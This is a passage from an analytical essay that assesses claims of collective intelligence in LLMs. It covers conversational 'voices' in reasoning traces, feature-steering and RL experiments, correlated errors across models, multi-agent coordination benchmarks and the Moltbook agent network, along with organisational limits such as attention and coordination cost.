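But every one of those debates had between two and eight speakers, so the check shows that the judge can tell people apart when several are present, without testing whether it would report one speaker for one person thinking aloud. This gap is serious because the judge's instructions list "wait", "but", correcting an error and moving to a new subproblem as possible signs of a new perspective, and a mathematician's private notes would contain all of these. Transcripts of single people solving problems aloud would have made a better control.

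### Steering one feature

Such counts cannot show whether conversation helps, so Kim and colleagues also ran interventions. The first used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a "distilled" model, meaning a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, in this case R1.

As a network runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. The researchers took an autoencoder with 32,768 features and estimated how often each feature was active in conversations. They picked number 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" and which a language model summarised as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66 per cent of the contexts that activated it were conversational. Then, at every token the model wrote, they added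 the feature to the activations of layer 15:

new activations = old activations + *s* × (direction of feature 30939)

The number *s* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the feature. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model scored 27.1 per cent without steering, 54.8 per cent with *s* at 10, and 23.8 per cent with *s* at −10. Positive steering made the model show all four conversational behaviours more often and check its result against the target almost six more times per puzzle.

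This is good causal evidence that the push raised accuracy, since the model and the puzzles stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that conversation raised accuracy, because the push could increase both through some other internal process, as noted in the LessWrong commentary. One candidate is persistence. In a published example, the steered model works at far greater length than the unsteered one, trying combination after combination before it finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Kim and colleagues adjusted their counts of conversational behaviour for length, but for accuracy they describe only an adjustment for the problem.

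The researchers also tested 300 random features with an above-average link to conversation and 300 with a below-average link. The conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. Conversational features therefore seem to help in general, but far less than the one the researchers had picked, which doubled accuracy.

Steering also activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues classed as related to personality or expertise, even after an adjustment for length. Those classes are very broad. The personality class includes a feature for words about gambling. Nearly half of all the features count as expertise, and the one whose use increased most responds to numbers and arithmetic. A model that does more arithmetic will activate more of these features without anything like a second expert being involved.

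### Rewarding only correct answers

The second intervention started from Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no post-training. Kim and colleagues trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning for 250 steps, with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

The reward scores accuracy and format as 1 or 0 each, and the format is correct if the reasoning and the answer sit between the required markers. Nothing in the reward favours conversation. During training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and question answering and conflict became more frequent. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed.

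The experiment supports the claim that a reward for accuracy alone can make conversational text more common. It does not show whether that text helped, because reinforcement learning also strengthens habits that merely accompany success. In the researchers' own example, from step 120, the judge found two voices, one that calculates and one that comments on progress ("Again, no luck"). The task was to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. After eight failed attempts, the trace ends with the conclusion that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14. A single failure does not cancel the overall trend, but the voices in this trace did not indicate good reasoning.

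Another experiment comes closest to testing conversation itself. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of the model, training them further on selected examples. One version learned from 500 dialogues among two to four invented characters, and another from single-voice solutions to the same problems. All the examples ended in correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the monologue version 28 per cent. A version with no fine-tuning solved 6 per cent, according to the LessWrong commentary, which took the figure from the chart. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at step 150 were 40 per cent for dialogue and 18 per cent for monologue.

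Because the researchers chose which examples each version saw, this is their best evidence that something about the dialogues causes faster learning. The evidence that dialogue leads to a better final result is less clear. Kim and colleagues write that the dialogue versions reach higher final accuracy, but in one caption they describe the two as converging. According to the LessWrong commentary, the Qwen versions converged but the Llama versions did not.

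It is also unclear which property of the dialogues helped. In one published example, a character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers, another points out the mistake and the first concedes. The single-voice solution to the same problem doesn't contain the mistake. Models trained on the dialogues may therefore have benefited from practice at correcting errors, which a monologue can also provide. The study did not test monologues with the same errors and corrections, which would separate the effect of error correction from that of multiple voices. The researchers also found that practice on Countdown dialogues helped models learn faster to spot false political claims. That comparison had no monologue version, so practice in any kind of written reasoning might have had the same effect.

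### Does the exchange produce the answer?

Kim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much conversation contributes to accuracy in full-sized models. For each behaviour, they multiplied how much more often reasoning models show it by how strongly it is associated with correct answers. They conclude that social behaviours account for just over 20 per cent of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy.

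The method is correlational, since nobody assigned the behaviours to the traces. The details also fit poorly with the idea of a productive debate. In the full table of results, each extra question and answer is associated with 0.9 points more accuracy and each positive role with 2 points more, while each perspective shift or conflict is associated with 0.6 points less. In total, positive roles contribute about 8 points to the advantage and question answering nearly 4, while shifts and conflicts subtract about 2 points each. Positive roles consist mostly of agreement, and a model is more likely to write "yes, that works" when a calculation has worked. Likewise, the negative figures do not prove that disagreement does harm, because a model that is stuck may write more objections. The published totals are also inconsistent. The part of the advantage that no measured behaviour explains is 6 points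 in the text and 25 in the table. The share of just over 20 per cent fits the table.

A more basic doubt is whether written reasoning reveals what determined the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares the text before and after the point where a model stops updating its answer. In all three models tested, "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers of reconsideration both before and after that point. Some of the apparent deliberation therefore happens after the model has settled on its answer. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), some researchers have used "wait" to make models reason longer, while others have found that removing such words can make reasoning more efficient.

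Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for personas in the activations instead of the text. They defined eight personas based on the stages of human problem-solving, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. To find the direction that corresponds to the planner, for example, they compared a model's activations when it was prompted to plan with its activations when it was prompted not to. They then tracked all eight directions while four models answered multiple-choice questions.

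If the voices in a trace correspond to distinct parts of the computation, the persona active inside the model should usually match the one in the text. The match was weak, and in two of the four models a fixed ranking of the personas by how common they were matched the text better. The eight persona directions predicted correct answers no more clearly than random directions did, and they amounted to only about two to four independent directions. Steering towards helpful personas raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models but cut it from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent in the fourth.

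This work weakens the inference that different voices in the text come from separate voices in the model. It was not a replication of Kim and colleagues' study, however, because it used different personas and mostly different models. Herrmann and colleagues warn that their terms do not imply distinct agents.

Kim and colleagues also decline to take sides on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The LessWrong commentary adds a simpler possibility, that the models have learned useful patterns of speech that only look like conversation. A later essay by some of the same researchers, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), states that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage on hard tasks. The experiments do not support a claim that strong. They show that one conversational feature improved a small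 model's arithmetic and that dialogues sped up the training of two others.

### Whether the voices are members

Even if the exchange improves the answers, that would not show that the instance is a collective. The performance sense requires comparing a group with its members working separately, and these voices cannot work separately, because each is a label that a judge attaches to certain sentences afterwards. Someone could prompt one instance to plan and another to verify, but that would be an AI group, and its results would be weak evidence about the voices in a single trace. The fine-tuning experiment compared two ways of writing rather than a group with its members.

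The voices also share one set of weights and one context window, so the "planner" could have drawn on anything available to the "verifier". Scouts in an ant colony, by contrast, have visited different nests. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes a similar objection to debates among separate copies of a model, which cannot give one another evidence from outside their shared weights. The objection is even stronger for voices that also share a context window.

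The exchange among the voices can still be useful. When an instance rechecks a sum, it adds a new result to the text, which can expose a slip. Rechecking is much less likely to supply a missing fact or correct a misconception in the weights. The gains should therefore be larger on puzzles like Countdown, where a wrong answer is easy to detect, than on questions of fact.

A novelist who writes a quarrel between two characters may understand the dispute better afterwards, but nobody would call the characters a committee. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people reasoned with less bias when they took a more distant view of their own problems, which suggests that inner dialogue is useful to individuals. A defender of the society of thought could reply that the comparison with a novelist is unfair, because a novelist has memories and plans that are not on the page, while an instance computes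 each new line from the text so far. This is a fair point about how much the text matters, but the instance is still one writer.

The case for the voices is no stronger in the other two senses. A group agent needs goals distinct from those of its members, and nothing in the study suggests that a "planner" or a "verifier" has goals of its own. The many-parts sense requires simple members, each confined to a piece of the problem, but the whole network generates every voice's text with access to the whole problem. The case would be stronger if researchers found that the voices came from separate mechanisms, which persisted from one problem to the next and could be switched off one at a time.

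### Minsky's society of mind and mixtures of experts

Kim and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as a forerunner. In his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which has a mind. When a child stacks blocks, for example, a building process activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. These processes are far simpler than the mind they make up, and they don't need a shared language. By contrast, the whole model produces every sentence of a voice in a chain of reasoning.

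Minsky's theory is therefore about collectives in the many-parts sense. If it applies to an LLM at all, it applies better to the units of the network than to the voices in the text, because the units can reasonably count as members in that sense. But the units in V3 qualify just as well, even though V3's reasoning reads like a monologue.

"Mixture of experts" is the name of a design for neural networks, and DeepSeek-R1 uses it. Some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, runs only a few of them and adds up their outputs:

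layer output = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the experts' outputs, and the weights *g* are zero for every expert the router leaves out to save computation. No expert works through a problem or writes text on its own. The router can select a different set for the next token, so even a short remark by a single "voice" may draw on many experts. The design also cannot explain Kim and colleagues' results, because V3 has the same architecture as R1, and the largest differences in conversational behaviour appeared in QwQ-32B, which has no such experts.

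## When several instances are more than a sum

Separate instances can draw on different information, unlike the voices in a single chain of reasoning. One instance may read a document that another never sees, try a different method or make a different mistake. It is therefore more reasonable to describe a group of instances as having members than to describe a chain of reasoning that way. But how much the group gains from its members depends on how much they differ.

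### How many members a group is worth

Suppose three voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Suppose three instances each answer correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 78.4 per cent. Voting gains nothing if they always err together, and accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

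Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and a formula from survey sampling measures where. Suppose *n* members have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*. The average of their errors then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent members would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

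*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A hundred members with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent members (100/50.5). Adding more members can't raise that number above 1/*r*, which is two here.

The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for votes, using a model in which one shared influence pushes all the voters the same way. If each voter is right with probability α, and ρ measures the strength of the shared influence, then even an unlimited number of voters will be wrong with probability

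Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the unlimited crowd is right about 77 per cent of the time, slightly less often than three independent voters.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On Stanford's leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after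 an adjustment for company and size, so a group of the best models may have less variety than a group of mediocre ones.

These are rates of agreement, not values of *r*, so they cannot go into the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' combined vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. If the models had made the same number of errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. Reasoning in writing before answering did not help, as it raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

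Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent members on such tasks, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. This comparison somewhat favours people because their own majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people share does not count as an error.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 smaller models with publicly available weights. The table applies the formula to the correlations from all three studies. The correlations are for different kinds of error, so small differences between rows mean little.

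| Group | Members | Average *r* | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models judging sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different models on a mix of easier tests (Chen) | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Different models on a harder test (Chen) | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Different models estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Copies of one model estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

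Much the same seems to be true of models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a related calculation and finds that 17 such models are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Copies of one model gain least from averaging because it cannot remove the errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and measured the errors in powers of ten. On each question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's typical answer, but that typical answer was usually wrong. If the true value is 1,000 and a model's estimates centre on 10,000, the average of thirty copies will be close to 10,000. Teams of thirty copies reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7 per cent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent if the errors had been independent and as often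 too high as too low.

Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but did not change the shared error. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken this agreement for confirmation. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

A vote can also waste knowledge the group has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the wrong answer often got more votes than the right one.

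Choosing the right member for each question would recover that knowledge. On the easier tests, a perfect chooser would have raised accuracy from the best model's 92.3 per cent to 96.7, but the four programs Chen tried achieved almost none of that gain. Even a perfect chooser fails when every member is wrong. In a larger pool of 67 models, all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

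Choosing a group's members carefully can still reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares sets of models chosen for diversity with other, equally capable sets. Majority votes by the diverse sets produced fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. But on that test the diverse sets also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered and got slightly fewer right. So the diverse sets made fewer errors partly because their members disagreed too much to settle on a wrong answer.

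### Synergy

All these results concern members who attempt the same question and pool their answers. A group can also gain when its members contribute different things that work only in combination. Information theory has a precise version of this idea, called synergy.

Toss two fair coins and record each as 0 or 1. Their parity is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only the first coin still has even odds of guessing the parity, and the same is true of the second coin. Someone who sees both knows the parity for certain. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

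*I*(first coin; parity) = 0  
*I*(second coin; parity) = 0  
*I*(both coins; parity) = 1

The whole bit is synergy, because neither coin alone provides any of it. The opposite is redundancy, as when two witnesses report the same coin and the second report adds nothing.

Synergy is evidence of a particular relation between parts and whole, one that a group needs for its members to complement one another. It does not require intelligence, as the coins show. Christoph Riedl looked for synergy among instances in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

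### A guessing game without communication

In Riedl's main experiment, ten instances of GPT-4.1 played a game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. In each round, every instance chose a whole number from 0 to 50. The instances could not communicate, and they were not told one another's guesses or the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

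The game is hard for identical players. If the target is 137 and all ten guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high. They can go back and forth for ever. To win, they have to guess differently, for example three guessing 13 and seven guessing 14, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number. In preliminary runs, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

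Riedl ran 200 groups of ten with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt added an invented biography for each instance, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The "theory of mind" prompt kept the biographies and also told each instance to think about what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

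The main formula compares the group's total with the separate contributions of its members. *V* is the group's error, meaning its total minus the target. *X*ₖ is the amount by which member *k*'s guess differs from an equal share of the target. For the calculation, Riedl reduced each of these to two categories, high and low. The score is

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next round) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next round)

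The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each member's current guess alone predicts the group's next error. A positive score means the total carries predictive information that the members' separate contributions do not account for. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because if all ten members carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

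A score can also be positive by chance, or because everyone narrows their guesses over time in the same way. Riedl therefore compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among members within a round, which keeps the round's total the same but destroys any lasting role a member may have. Another rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which breaks longer-run connections between members' behaviour. If the real scores are higher than the shuffled ones, the excess depends on whatever the shuffle destroyed. Riedl also removed steady trends from the guesses and compared the groups with simulated players who mechanically guessed the midpoint.

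The evidence for synergy is real but weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, no more than would be expected by chance. The result is highly significant only when all the groups are pooled, because many small differences in the same direction add up. Pooled scores were above the shuffled baseline with each of the three prompts. A separate test for synergy between pairs of members was positive in 32 per cent of groups. Surprisingly, the rate was lowest with the theory of mind prompt, at 18 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the plain prompt and 44 per cent for the persona prompt.

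The theory of mind prompt had a clearer effect on coordination. The guesses of three members jointly predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled data only with that prompt. The best pair among the three predicted it just as well, so the guesses were mostly redundant, with members moving together towards the target. More groups with this prompt also had members with stable differences, such as a habit of guessing high. Riedl interprets this as groups combining different roles with a shared goal. His interpretation fits much of the data, but some tests depended on how he removed the trends. In one stricter analysis, which used three categories instead of two, only the theory of mind groups showed synergy after one correction, and only the other two sets of groups showed it after another.

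The overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. A further analysis suggested that the theory of mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

The experiment therefore shows that wording can change how instances coordinate, even when they cannot communicate. It does not show that a coordinated group beats a single instance, and Riedl says this was not his aim. A single player who could name the total directly would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The group's difficulty comes from dividing the guess into ten parts. Its coordination is closest to collective intelligence in the many-parts sense, since no member knows the whole state of the game.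 The members are not simple, though. Instances of the reasoning model Qwen3 tried to work out what the others might do and got stuck in loops, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### Gains from organisation and gains from spending more

When an AI group beats a single instance, it has usually used several times as much computing. The single instance might have done as well with the same resources, by working longer or making several attempts. Fan and colleagues propose dividing the group's performance by the best performance of one agent with an equal budget. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration.

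He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, turn the idea into a series of three tests, which they call the equal-budget ladder. They count the tokens that a group writes and work out how many independent agents the same tokens would pay for. If the answer is *n*, the levels are:

1. The group beats one independent agent.
2. The group beats a majority vote of *n* independent agents.
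3. The group is right more often than at least one of the *n* independent agents is.

The third level is very demanding. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four independent agents solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Picking from their answers would achieve 76 per cent accuracy only if the judge always recognised a correct one. A group that does better must have produced correct answers through its members' exchanges, because picking from their separate answers could not have been enough. The "virtual" groups of marmosets provided a similar baseline.

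Interaction added little on tasks where every member saw the same information. He and colleagues tested three earlier methods (a debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that hands out subtasks) on six benchmarks. None beat the vote on any benchmark. On graduate-level science questions, four agents running a stronger model scored about 90 per cent whether they debated or used a message board, which was not reliably better than one agent. In one case, three confident members overruled the only one with the right answer. Since the agents all had the same evidence, they mostly told one another what they already knew.

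The results were different when each member held facts the others lacked. In the HiddenBench benchmark, four agents have to make a decision together. The facts they all know point to a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among them. Psychologists use the same design to study human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The table shows the results for groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents on 65 such decisions. The last column gives the accuracy a group must exceed to reach level 3.

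| What the members do | Accuracy | Budget, in independent agents | At least one independent agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post freely on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Debate for two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Debate for three rounds, knowing that the facts are split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Forward only their own facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate method and used the fewest resources. In free discussion, members passed on conclusions they had drawn from incomplete facts, and the others adopted these conclusions instead of learning the missing facts. A group's gain therefore depends more on what its members pass on than on how much they talk.

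This is a real gain from organisation, but it solves a problem that the experiment created by dividing the facts among the agents. One agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94 per cent, almost as much as the best group. If the facts fit into one context window and nothing prevents one instance from seeing them all, there is little reason to divide them. The budget counts only the tokens that agents write, although reading long messages also takes computation.

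The case for groups is stronger when the material is too large for any one agent. In another of He and colleagues' tests, the answer was spread over a collection of documents that no agent could read in full. Four agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20 per cent. When the researchers assigned three agents to read separate parts and a fourth to combine the findings, the score rose to 93 per cent. When an equivalent number of agents worked independently, at least one was right only about 17 per cent of the time. The group with assigned roles is clearly collectively intelligent in the performance sense, though people designed its organisation.

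Agents can sometimes organise themselves. In one version of HiddenBench, each agent could read one message or give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs with Qwen3.8-27B, one member collected enough allowances to read everything and became a hub. Permitting these transfers raised accuracy from 50 to 68 per cent. But the groups used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, with about two thirds of those tokens going to negotiating and waiting, and they did not reach level 3. Of five other models, only one formed any hubs, in less than 5 per cent of its runs.

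Training can make a model work better in a group without making it much better alone. He and colleagues repeatedly trained a smaller Qwen model on messages from its own group discussions that had passed an automatic check. Over five generations, the accuracy of groups of four rose from 51 to 89 per cent on tasks where each agent had only some of the facts. A trained agent with only its own share of the facts remained below 18 per cent. The group figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose between versions and to measure accuracy. The check also relied on answers from copies of the original model that had seen all the facts. Even so, there is a clear sense here in which an ability can belong to a group, since the trained agents do well only when they can exchange what they know.

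### A general factor of group performance

Beating a good baseline on one task does not make a group intelligent in general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation.

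Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in scores. The factor also predicted performance on a more complex task that was not used to calculate it. It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of a group's members, and more closely related to how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation.

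Critics have questioned both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed several studies and argued that a general factor described their data poorly. They pointed out that tasks can appear related because some participants make little effort on any of them. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither the number of women in a group nor turn-taking had the predicted effect.

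A later meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), supports the factor with much more data, from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It also finds that the way a group works together predicts the factor better than its members' individual skill does. Riedl led the analysis and Woolley co-authored it, so it is not an independent test of the original claim. With this much data, the factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of a few samples, but researchers still dispute the role of individual ability.

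Finding such a factor in AI groups would require many groups, each attempting the same wide range of tasks. Riedl's guessing experiment had hundreds of groups but only one task. His work with colleagues used many tasks, but it compared each method with independent agents one task at a time and did not look for a factor across tasks. Those results give some reason to doubt that organisation alone would produce one. Passing on facts helps greatly when members hold different facts and hardly at all when they hold the same ones, so a method that makes a group excellent at one task may not help it on another. If AI groups did show a general factor, researchers would also have to check that it was not simply the ability of the underlying model. They could compare groups that run the same model but work together in different ways.

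### Whether Moltbook is a collective

The groups in these experiments had a handful of members and an assigned task. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has neither limit. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments and topic-based communities, and more than a million agents registered within a few months. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* describes such platforms as "embryonic glimpses" of a future in which billions of minds interact.

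In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the population could solve problems together. They posted three kinds of task from accounts they had made to look like those of ordinary agents. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the population had to answer better than the best individual model. In others, agents had to combine information that several contributors had posted, and in the easiest they had to continue a count.

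The population failed at every level. Its answers to the hard questions were far less accurate than those of leading models working alone, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant. Most of the posts that required combining information received no response, though agents that did respond often combined it correctly. Even the counting posts mostly went unanswered.

This is strong evidence that a large number of capable agents does not automatically form a capable group. It is weaker evidence about what those agents could do together, since none of them had any reason to work on the tasks. A difficult exam question posted on a public noticeboard might also get few good answers, and we would learn little from that about the abilities of the people who walked past.

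Observations of ordinary activity on Moltbook suggest little sustained exchange. Lu, Meng and colleagues analysed 2.36 million posts from January to March 2026 and report that 93.5 per cent received no reply (*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, 2026). A few agents attracted most of the interaction. The inequality of participation was 0.86 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to nearly 1 (extreme concentration), compared with 0.37 for face-to-face contacts at a conference and 0.21 for a sample of Reddit discussions. In a typical large thread, many agents commented on a popular post without answering one another.

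Lu and colleagues' experiments with 22 language models do not establish their conclusion that the pattern of connections, rather than the ability of the agents, prevents collective behaviour. Their measure of the connections was the same for every model because the researchers decided which agents would interact. The agents matter too, since with identical connections the share of them adopting a proposed norm ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. Connections clearly matter, but more group discussion does not always help. In a separate simulation with simple programmed agents, a norm that began with 5 per cent of the population spread to more than 90 per cent when agents interacted in pairs, but hardly spread when they interacted in groups of three or five.

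It is also uncertain how much of the activity came from autonomous agents. Lu and colleagues found at least one sign of coordinated puppet accounts, such as duplicated content or synchronised posting, in 66.1 per cent of agents. These signs can be false alarms, but they make it risky to treat each account as a separate member. The share of posts without replies may also depend on how researchers collected the data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 19 million comments, six times as many as Lu and colleagues have, from a similar number of active agents.

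That study finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, for example in how popularity and activity are distributed. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) likewise finds that the network's overall scaling resembles that of human networks, though its internal organisation differs markedly. Such regularities are weak evidence of a collective. A site that displays popular posts more prominently can make attention unequal without any cooperation among its users, and models trained on human forums can imitate their style. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the evidence may show either a "thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour or a form of social behaviour among agents that is quite unlike human conversation.

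The best evidence that the agents influenced one another comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 of them for a month. Agents responded strongly to social rewards, and their behaviour converged on the norms of particular communities. They also enforced those norms on others, which agents posting independently would not do. Moltbook may therefore contain communities with some social life of their own. But a shared norm does not solve a problem on its own, and the population as a whole had no joint task, no division of labour and no way to settle on a common answer.

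## Limits that AI groups share with organisations

Unlike Moltbook's population, firms and government departments have a joint task, a division of labour and ways to settle disagreements, but they still lose information, duplicate work and let mistakes through. Some of these failures come from human motives such as ambition or fear of blame. Others arise whenever several workers of limited capacity share a job, so AI groups have them too.

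For example, a team of six might add discount codes to an online shop. A coordinator divides the job among four coders, who write the storage for the codes, the price calculation, the checkout page and the receipts. A reviewer checks the result before customers see it. The team members could all be people or all be instances of a language model.

### Limited attention

Herbert Simon's account of organisations starts from the idea that a person can take in only a small part of a complicated world. People therefore look for a solution that is good enough instead of the best possible one, which Simon called satisficing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi explain that, on this view, institutions spread the gathering of knowledge over many limited minds and direct each one's attention. A firm does this when it gives a department only one kind of problem.

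The context window sets a similar limit on an instance, one that comes from finite capacity rather than motives. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues list it among the hard constraints on AI agents, along with fixed computing budgets and restricted permissions. If the shop's whole program doesn't fit in one window, the coordinator has to choose which files each coder reads, and a coder who never sees how the receipts show prices may write a calculation that doesn't match them.

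Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, measured how much a group's results depend on which agents read which information. Han uses "institution" for the rules that decide what each agent sees, which reports the group accepts and how the final decision-maker receives them. One puzzle had twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards. A card might, for example, rule out answers K and E. Instances of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, copied their cards into a standard form. Under the rules, each copy was checked against its card, and valid copies went into a shared table. Another instance then used the table to answer the puzzle.

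With three workers and two cards each, 36 per cent of the decisive clues reached the table, and the answer was right 26 per cent of the time. With four cards each, 76 per cent of the clues reached the table, and the answer was right 96 per cent of the time. Four workers who covered all sixteen cards between them were always right. They scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times as large that had the same number of calls but no table. Han designed the puzzle so that the pooled cards would settle it, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. The result does show that a group can fail because information doesn't get where it is needed, and that a cleverer member would not help in such a case.

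An AI group can loosen this limit by copying its members, which a firm cannot do with its employees. Copying the text in an instance's context window copies everything the instance has learned on the job. The shop could brief one instance on its software and then fork it, starting all four coders from that point. This avoids briefing each coder separately, but it also copies any misunderstanding from the briefing, and whatever each copy learns afterwards is again unknown to the others.

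### The cost of coordination

If every member of a group may need to talk to every other, the number of possible links among *n* members is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Linking every member to every other takes 10 links for five members, 15 for the shop's six and 1,225 for fifty. A hierarchy in which everyone but the head reports to one superior needs only *n* − 1 links, which is 5 for the shop and 49 for a group of fifty. But messages between branches then have to pass through superiors, whose attention is limited.

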